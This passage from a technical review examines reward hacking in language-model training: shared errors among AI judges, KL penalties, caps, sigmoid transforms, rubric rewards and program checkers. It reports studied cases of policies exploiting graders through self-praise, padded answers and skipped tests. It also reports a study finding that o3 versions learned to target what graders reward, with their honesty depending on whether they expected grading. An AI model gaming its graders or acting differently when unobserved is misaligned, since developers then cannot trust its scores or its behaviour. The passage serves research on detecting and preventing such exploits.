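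*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) found that pairwise correlations predicted simultaneous failures well, but it tested only 12 models on a multiple-choice medical test. That fits Chen's results. Chen's models answered questions rather than judging answers, but a judge without a reference answer often has to solve the problem too.

### Panels that beat single judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The first three rows below show agreement with human judgements, corrected for chance. The last shows the correlation with users' rankings of chatbots.

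| Test | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 and its average member on every test, but it only narrowly beat its best member on two of the question-answering tests and lost to it on HotpotQA. The study mainly compared the panel with GPT-4, not with the average judge as Kohli describes. GPT-4 did badly at checking whether an answer contained the reference answer, and Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using too much outside knowledge. Prompting it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

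Still, much of the disagreement comes from whether a panel is compared with the average judge or the best one. Kohli's nine judges were right on 67.5% of the MNLI items on average. Their panel beat that average by 4.5 percentage points, but it beat the best judge by only 0.2. A developer without trusted labels can't find out which judge is best, so a panel is a sensible way to avoid relying on a bad one.

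Some panels beat their best member by more. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product descriptions at Amazon. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, yet their vote scored 95.2% against 92.1% for the best judge. However, the researchers had accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review because the panel agreed with them. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 12 wrong. Agreeing with a wrong label counted as a correct answer for the panel, so its real lead is probably smaller.

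Whether a vote beats the best judge also depends on how much the judges differ in accuracy. Chen tested every trio from 15 models on a hard set of questions, and the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the trio. But among models of similar accuracy, a mixed trio beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate members of five- and seven-judge panels with weaker judges that made different mistakes, which improved accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

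### Different people or just different companies?

Google's topicality score combines anchors, body text and clicks, which come from different people. Other site owners write anchors to recommend a page, the page's owner writes the body text to describe a subject, and searchers click while looking for an answer. These inputs aren't fully independent, because people link to pages they found through Google, and a spammer can buy both links and clicks. Google hasn't published how correlated the inputs' errors are, so the case for their diversity is based on who produces them, not on a measurement like Kohli's.

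AI judges from different companies all get the same answer to judge and do the same task, and the companies probably trained them on much of the same text, so the judges aren't different in that sense. They are more like the rival search engines that all made the "miserable failure" mistake because they relied on the same links.

A panel of AI judges is also easier to manipulate than a set of search signals. A retailer that buys links must still find a way to get clicks, whereas a policy that changes its wording changes what every judge sees. Judges would differ more, as search signals do, if they used different evidence. For example, one could run the code in an answer while another recorded whether the user had to ask again.

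### Answers written to please the judges

All these audits tested models on a fixed set of questions or answers, none written by a policy trained against those models. On the answers that training favours, the judges' errors could be more or less correlated than in the audits. If the policy exploits a quirk of one judge, the panel will probably protect better than an effective number of 2.18 suggests, but if it learns a confident tone that all nine judges overrate, the panel will protect no better than one judge.

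*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a single judge's ordinary accuracy didn't predict whether a policy would exploit it. Exploitation also depended on the policy's habits before training.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Policies trained against either kind eventually got near-maximum scores from those judges. A separate, larger judge revealed severe reward hacking by the policies trained against non-reasoning judges, but gave increasingly high scores to those trained against reasoning judges. The latter policies may have improved, or they may have found something that both the reasoning judges and the larger judge overrate. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because reasoning made judges' errors more alike in Kohli's audit. To test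 how well a panel of judges resists reward hacking, researchers would need to train a policy against some of the judges and then measure every judge's errors on its answers, with people or a program deciding which answers are right.

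## Experiments with penalties and limits on reward

Adding graders doesn't remove the errors they share, so developers also try to limit what a policy can gain from an overrated answer. They can keep the policy close to its starting model, penalise one known exploit, make very high scores count for less, or lower the reward for answers on which the graders disagree. Any of these can also discourage good answers, and few of the experiments measure by how much.

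### Staying close to the starting model

According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, the trained policy falls further short of the ideal as the reward model's error grows and as β, the weight of the KL penalty, shrinks. That doesn't make a large β safe, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct solutions, 5% exploits that fool the grader, and 75% failures. The grader gives 1 point to correct solutions and exploits alike, and 0 to failures. The formula for the ideal policy then gives:

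| | Correct | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Strong penalty (β = 1) | 38% | 10% | 52% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The ratio of correct solutions to exploits stays at four to one in every row because the penalty can't separate answers that the grader scores equally. Strengthening the penalty halves both the exploits and the correct solutions.

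*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured this drawback in training against a flawed answer-checker. Over ten runs, raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training with a weaker penalty had made exploits rarer among accepted answers than in the starting model, and the stronger penalty undid that. In another setup without the penalty, exploits took over and accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero. The penalty therefore helps only if the starting model's mix of answers is better than the mix training would reach without it, which is why the paper concludes that "KL is not a free defense".

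Results with learned graders are mixed. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma2-2B. Raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score, but the policy won more comparisons with the starting model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* left the penalty out by default because the researchers hadn't seen it improve performance. These results needn't conflict, since the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a reward for the model's confidence in its own output. A penalty of 0.005 slowed the resulting decline but didn't stop it.

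### Penalising a known exploit

If developers know what the policy is exploiting, they can penalise that directly. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), on training models to use tools safely, subtracts a length penalty from the reward for each turn:

$$p=\max\left(0,\ \frac{L-400}{400}\right)$$

Here L is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A turn of 400 tokens loses nothing, one of 600 loses 0.5, and one of 1,200 loses 2. The rest of the reward adds up to at most 5, so a turn that needs 1,200 tokens loses two fifths of the maximum, however good it is.

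The model in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) names the emotions it recognises. The metric ignored synonyms, so the model could list extra words without penalty and might gain a match. The researchers multiplied the reward by a factor that penalises long lists, and tried three versions from strict to loose.

The toy experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) shows that removing an exploit may achieve little. A simulated cleaning agent could earn proxy reward by covering dirt instead of delivering it for disposal. When trained on the proxy alone, it covered dirt twice and delivered none. When trained with a constraint against covering dirt, it stopped, and its true reward rose from 0 to 2 out of a possible 4. Both agents scored 23 on the proxy, so their proxy scores did not show which one was cleaning.

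A measure aimed at a well-known exploit can fail to stop it. ODIN is a reward model with one output for length and another for quality, and developers train the policy only on the quality output. When Fu and colleagues tested it, the policy's answers were four times as long as the starting model's, and longer than those of a policy trained with no countermeasure. A penalty may also just lead training to a different exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that training kept finding loopholes that satisfied the modified rules, and that KL penalties changed this only marginally.

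### Limiting the gain from one score

A cap needs no knowledge of the exploit. It replaces the score r with min(r, c), so nothing above c counts. Fu and colleagues found that lowering the cap had much the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty. Their preferred limit is smoother:

$$r'=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r_ref is the score of the starting model's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, r′ is the probability that the reward model would rank the new answer higher. An answer with the same score gets 0.5, and one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88. Raising the lead from 5 points to 10 adds less than 0.01 to r′.

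They compared this with other methods on Gemma2-2B, training for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the final policies' answers against the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Win rate | Average length, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 4.1 times |
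| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Clipping also limits the score, but it failed completely, probably because its limits depend on the running mean and so rise as the policy learns to score higher.

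The contrast with the raw score makes the sigmoid look better than it is. All these runs used a KL weight of only 0.005, although Fu and colleagues had found that 0.1 worked better than 0.01. They also say that the sigmoid did little to improve the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, which gave a developer more time to stop training but would help much less if the developer could already tell when to stop.

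Some of the sigmoid's benefit may also be unrelated to exploits. In a second set of experiments, a larger Gemma model trained on raw scores eventually broke down and its proxy score collapsed, whereas in over-optimisation the proxy score keeps rising. Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the critic, a network that predicts future reward during training and works poorly when rewards are very large. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, a training method that has no critic. In a small check of the AI judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers themselves and gave the sigmoid policies win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

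### Two rewards at once

Limits on single scores also change what happens when developers add scores together. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a limit from a definition of success. Call an answer good if the reward model would prefer it to some reference answer. The aim is a policy that answers as the starting model would if it gave only good answers. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to π_ref(y|x) × P(good). With β = 1, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(reward), so the two match if the reward is the logarithm of P(good):

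$$u=\ln\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Training on raw scores makes the second answer ten times as likely relative to the first, but the transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as likely. The transform is sensible if the reward model can't reliably distinguish between such good answers, but if it can, the transform discards a real improvement.

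If an answer should be both helpful and harmless, the aim is to make it likely to be good on both counts. If the two judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the two separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of the transformed rewards. The first two answers below are Wang and colleagues' example, and the third is more extreme.

| Probability of beating the helpfulness reference | Probability of beating the harmlessness reference | Sum of raw scores | Sum of log-sigmoids | Sum of sigmoids |
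|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.39 | −0.21 | 1.80 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | −0.81 | 1.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 4.62 | −4.61 | 1.01 |

The raw sum puts the useless but extremely harmless answer first, because its huge harmlessness score makes up for its failure to help. Both transforms put it last. Once an answer is very likely to beat the reference on one count, a higher score on that count adds almost nothing, so raising the total much requires improving on the other. The log-sigmoid is stricter because it has no lower limit, whereas with the sigmoid a complete failure on one count can't lower the total by more than 1 point.

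Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid with two reward models of 220 million parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with various KL weights, and used a larger reward model to measure how often an answer beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed scores did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores at every KL distance, and its lead was largest far from the starting model. With a single reward, the transform also reduced two known faults, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

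For helpfulness alone, the reference was the score that 85% of the starting model's answers to the same prompt fell below. Using the same reference for every prompt gave worse results than using no transform, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary and can differ between prompts.

This kind of transform cannot help best-of-n with a single reward model, because the highest-scoring answer stays the highest. It can help when several rewards are added together, and Wang and colleagues found that it did with up to 191 answers per prompt. But an answer that both reward models score too highly still gets a high total.

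Some developers use a cruder rule to require success on every measure. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward equal to the minimum of three pass-or-fail scores, for format, length and diversity. A reply that fails any of them gets zero, so variety cannot make up for a broken format, but an excellent reply just over the length limit gets the same reward as gibberish.

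### Aiming for a target score

Another way to limit gains is to tell the policy what score to reach. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for each reward's proxy point, the value beyond which raising it lowers true quality. Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each average reward to equal its target θ:

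$$\max_{\pi}\ -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sum_i \xi_i\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

Training adjusts the weights ξ along with the policy. If reward i is below its target, its weight rises and training puts more emphasis on increasing it. If the reward is above its target, its weight falls and can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down.

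The experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the wording of the model's reply overlapped with that of the real reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used the average of several other measures of wording and variety as a proxy for true quality. The two rewards were correlated, and the best pair of targets differed from the proxy points the researchers had found for each reward separately. Over five runs, the method did better than ordinary training with a KL penalty. It also remained more stable when the researchers trained three times as long.

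Setting the targets 10% too high led to over-optimisation, and setting them 10% too low made quality level off early. A developer therefore needs to know the proxy points fairly precisely, and finding them requires some measurement of true quality. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reran the method with a learned reward model, finding the proxy point still required a gold model. A fixed target also blocks real improvement, because a policy that writes better replies may warrant a higher average reward than the target allows.

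### Distrusting answers that graders dispute

Caps treat every high score alike. An ensemble can be more selective, because disagreement between graders suggests that a particular score is unreliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the three usual ways of combining scores from one expression. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the graders with the lowest scores, but pays β times the KL distance between the new weights and equal ones. The adversary does best by weighting each grader in proportion to exp(−r_j/β), which gives a combined score of

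$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{-r_j/\beta}\right)$$

With a very large β, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the weights, so the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, so the result is the minimum. In between, the result is approximately the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, and exactly that if the scores follow a normal distribution.

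The approximation can be poor for a small ensemble. The off-topic answer in the earlier example got scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7:

| β | Exact expression | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 1.22 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | −26.6 |

No grader scored the answer below 1, so the ensemble's scores don't justify a value of −26.6. The variance rule also subtracts the same amount whether the outlier is high or low. If the scores are instead 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, the exact expression at β = 1 gives 2.60, down from a mean of 5.8. This reduction is useful if the low score reflects a real flaw, but if that score is wrong, a good answer loses more than half its score.

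The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains the best policy. According to the paper, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71% with five graders. Neither the expression nor the rules it covers can detect errors the graders share.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the score instead of subtracting from it:

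$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\,\sigma_m+b\,\sigma_h)}$$

Here μ is the average estimate of an action's value, σ_m is the spread of the model's estimates and σ_h is the spread of human ratings. The constants λ, a and b set how much uncertainty matters. In the main comparison, an agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that gave a reward but were bad for the true objective. The method cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274.0. The average observed reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Some of that drop was intended, since the traps had supplied most of the reward. But reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, so the agent probably didn't reach it often.

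The test was also unusually favourable. The human ratings came from three simulated annotators, one of whom gave erratic scores only in the traps, so uncertainty was high where the agent should not go. Reward models that all overrate long answers would not produce high uncertainty about those answers. The formula doesn't suit reward models well either, because their zero point is arbitrary. If uncertainty doubles the denominator, a score of −4 becomes −2, so a bad answer gets a better score because the graders are unsure about it.

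*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for fragile scores using only one reward model. The training method makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it scores below. It calculates Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the answer's score to the other side of the average, and multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 1, an answer with Δ = 4 keeps 75% of its effect and one with Δ = 1 keeps none. When Δ is below 1, the factor is negative, so training makes the most fragile high-scoring answers less likely.

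Ono and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a test bed for methods that learn from human feedback. A gold model judged the outputs, and in most settings the method had a higher win rate than the alternatives, which included an ensemble with a variance penalty.

### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution makes a policy less safe, contrary to the assumption behind all these measures. They trained Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, by direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. This method has its own β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained three versions further against an ensemble of three small reward models, while tracking accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage by how much faster the proxy score grew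 than accuracy, each relative to its starting value, added up over the periods when the proxy was ahead.

| β in the first stage | Damage in the second stage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

The most cautious version suffered nearly five times as much damage as the least cautious. But there are only three results, without margins of error. Three random numbers come out in increasing order one time in six, so the claimed significance level of under 5% can't be right for a rank correlation of three points. The weight of the KL penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so the runs differed in both stages.

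The damage measure has a more serious problem. In the least cautious run, the gap between proxy and accuracy fell as low as −3 million, meaning accuracy had grown far more than the proxy. Such a large number probably comes from dividing by a starting accuracy of zero plus a tiny constant, about 0.0000001. A later accuracy of 36% would then count as growth of 3 million. Negative gaps add nothing to the damage, so this run may look safe only because its first batch of answers happened to be all wrong.

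The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that caution makes the policy's output less varied and therefore easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But all three versions had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of what they claim. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that caution backfires. *Wrong the Same Way* makes a better case against maximum caution, because it measured how much a strong penalty reduced accuracy.

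### Demotion, devaluation and innocent answers

Google's link penalties at first demoted whole sites and later mostly stopped manipulated links from counting. The measures for language models divide in a similar way:

| Measure | Closest equivalent in search | Good answers it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Demotion, but without evidence of manipulation | Those the starting model rarely gave |
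| Length penalty | Demotion | Those that need to be long |
| Variance penalty | Demotion | Those that one grader misjudges |
| Cap or sigmoid | Devaluation | Those that deserve a very high score |
| Smaller effect on training | Mostly devaluation | Those whose scores are fragile |

Moskovitz's method combines a limit with a penalty, because extra reward stops helping at the target and starts to hurt above it. A cap is less selective than Google's devaluation, which is meant to discount only manipulated links. The cap ignores all reward above the limit, including reward that a good answer has earned.

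When Google demoted sites for bad links, people could harm competitors by pointing such links at them. Demotion doesn't carry this risk in training, because nobody can pad a rival policy's answers to get them penalised. Devaluation through a cap also creates no pressure to remove an exploit that reaches the limit, since the exploit then earns as much as an excellent answer. Penalising an exploit therefore makes more sense in training than it did for Google, provided developers can detect the exploit reliably.

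The KL penalty detects nothing, so it hurts innocent answers much as Penguin hurt innocent sites. In the formula for the ideal policy, a rare answer becomes as likely as a common one only if its score is higher by

$$\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{common answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rare answer})}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a mediocre answer half the time and an excellent one 0.1% of the time. The excellent answer needs a lead of 0.06 points if β is 0.01, but 1.24 points if β is 0.2. An equally rare exploit needs the same lead. Whether a larger β is worthwhile depends on how many of the unusual high-scoring answers are really good, which the penalty does not measure.

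Site owners could complain about a search penalty and disavow bad links, but developers get no such complaints when a training penalty keeps a policy from learning a good answer. To measure how much a penalty hurts performance, they would have to train with several penalty weights and compare the policies on tasks where they can check the answers.

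## Repairing a grader that was learned from data

When one of Google's hand-crafted signals rises too early, an engineer can move its midpoint. A reward model has no midpoint to move. Liu and colleagues describe its final step as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\eta_1\phi_1(x,y)+\eta_2\phi_2(x,y)+\dots+\eta_d\phi_d(x,y)$$

Here the φ's are numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the answer, and the η's are weights. If the φ's stayed fixed, finding the weights would be an ordinary logistic regression, much like the regressions behind many of Google's signals. But a Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 unnamed φ's, and training usually changes them along with the weights. Lowering the weights that make the model prefer long answers would also change scores that were already correct.

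Developers therefore repair a grader by collecting new comparisons for it to learn from, writing out criteria for an AI judge to apply, or replacing the judge with a program.

### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

Optimisation moves the policy away from the answers that the reward model learned from, so an obvious repair is to collect comparisons of the new answers, train a new reward model on them, and optimise the policy again. Several companies were already doing this when Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) published the first systematic study of how over-optimisation changes from round to round, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

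They ran four rounds. In each one, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive at those distances, though most of the improvement had come by the third. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, but that method used up to four times as much data, so its lead doesn't show that fresh comparisons are especially valuable. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, which is better evidence of their value because it used no more data.

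Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models and averaging their scores with those of the newest model. With small reward models, this did no better than using the newest alone, perhaps because the old ones still made the mistakes that the new comparisons had corrected. With 160 million parameters per model, ensembles improved a lot and did almost as well as pooling the data.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the safest choice, since a better reward model didn't undo what the policy had already learned. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round.

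Every version still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds. Each new reward model was accurate on outputs similar to those in its training comparisons, but became less accurate as the policy's outputs moved away from them, much as a new Google bomb could work until the next detection run. Retraining also can't correct a preference that the labellers hold, such as a liking for flattery.

### Training on known exploits

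If developers know what a policy exploits, they can choose training data to counter it. DeepSeek did this for the reward model that scored the helpfulness of its reasoning model, R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order to offset any preference for the one it read first. The company kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset, which left 66,000 pairs.

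The policy still exploited the reward model. As training went on, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming problems from Codeforces, a contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The reward model's training data had countered two known biases, but an AI judge had labeled that data, so the reward model could still learn to overrate anything else the judge overrated.

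Researchers usually don't know all of a grader's flaws, which makes it hard to study how policies find them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding flaws on purpose. One AI judge scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, with one such bonus at a time. On instruction-following tasks, the results were:

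| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 |
| A particular format | 301 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never |

The policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7% on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without a bonus.

Policies tended to find a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. During the first 60 steps, the odds of using the rewarded words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, the ratio was only 0.53. Ordinary training towards good answers makes the first kind of feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often and learns to produce the feature. This pattern is based on only six runs, but it fits Eisenstein's experiments, where people slightly preferred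 longer summaries and the policy developed a strong habit of writing them.

The blessing bonus was available throughout training, yet the policy never exploited it. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a grader has no serious flaws. A longer run, or a policy that behaves differently, might still reveal some.

### Written criteria

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of things to check. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes between 7 and 20 criteria for that question. An AI judge decides whether a new answer meets each one, and the reward is

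$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

This restores some of the control that Google's engineers have. A developer can see which criterion the judge wrongly credited, then reword it or change its weight.

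Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with other rewards by training policies on medical questions and testing them on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
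| Rubrics that a model wrote with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |

For the rubric scores in the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. This generally worked better than the weighted sum, but a developer can no longer see exactly how each criterion affected the score. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, both gave the rewards in training and graded the main medical tests, so some of the improvement may come from answers that it overrates. On multiple-choice science questions, which leave less room for that, the best rubric method beat the plain rating by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

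### How policies exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such judges are during training. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from different companies checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The table shows the share of new credits that all three rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
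|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

The weaker judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but the two made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted answers that mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. This is another case of different judges sharing errors, although both came from the same company.

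A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. In medicine, when the three checking models used the rubric, they preferred the answer from the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

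Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely cause in the rubrics. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. Three judges from three companies gave the same wrong verdict because they all applied the same rubric, and changing the question they had to answer reversed the verdict. HealthBench has a milder imbalance, with 76% of its weight on inclusion, so it may also overstate the benefit of training with rubrics.

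Developers can add criteria that penalise known tricks, but listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a method that needs no new criteria. At every training step they dropped a random 30% or 50% of the rubric and scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time.

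On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5% when scored by a stronger judge, and averaged 50.4% over the last 200 training steps. Dropping half the grading criteria raised the peak to 69.8% and the later average to 57.4%. In medicine, it raised the later average by only 2 points and hardly changed the peak. Dropout mostly slows the decline, so a developer who could already stop training at the peak would gain little from it.

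Dropping criteria at random is also less effective when several of them reward the same habit. If three criteria do, and each is dropped with a probability of one half, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

### Programs that check answers

For some tasks, developers can avoid learned graders. To train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer to each mathematics problem in a fixed format so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code on test cases. The only other reward was for following the required format.

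According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models in this training because they were open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, adds that DeepSeek gave up on scoring individual steps of reasoning. Steps were hard to define and check, and DeepSeek concluded that using a model to score them "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

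During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows how far training can go with a grader that checks only the answer and its format, though it isn't a controlled comparison with a neural reward model. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

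A grader written as a program can also have loopholes. For example, a coding model may learn to mark difficult tests as ones to skip. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model can do this out of narrow habit, without reasoning about how it will be graded. They studied a model's broader tendency to work out what its grader rewards and do that. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

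To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain style of Python code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy then used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the model's gap in favour of the grader would be 50 percentage points.

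Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. To check the method, they also measured OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a copy of it that other researchers had trained to exploit graders. The original model's average gap was 33 points, and the copy's gap was 86.

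This matters for every repair in use, because if developers start to penalise an exploit, such a model may learn only that graders now penalise it, and may still use the exploit where it predicts no grading. In two tests, how honestly the late version of o3 behaved depended heavily on the claims about the grader in its documents. Those versions were not released, so the results don't show how common this behaviour is in deployed models.

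### Combining programs with learned graders

In many tasks, a program can check only some parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining programs and rubrics worked better than using either alone. In other work it covers, rubrics penalised faulty reasoning that an answer-checker would have accepted.

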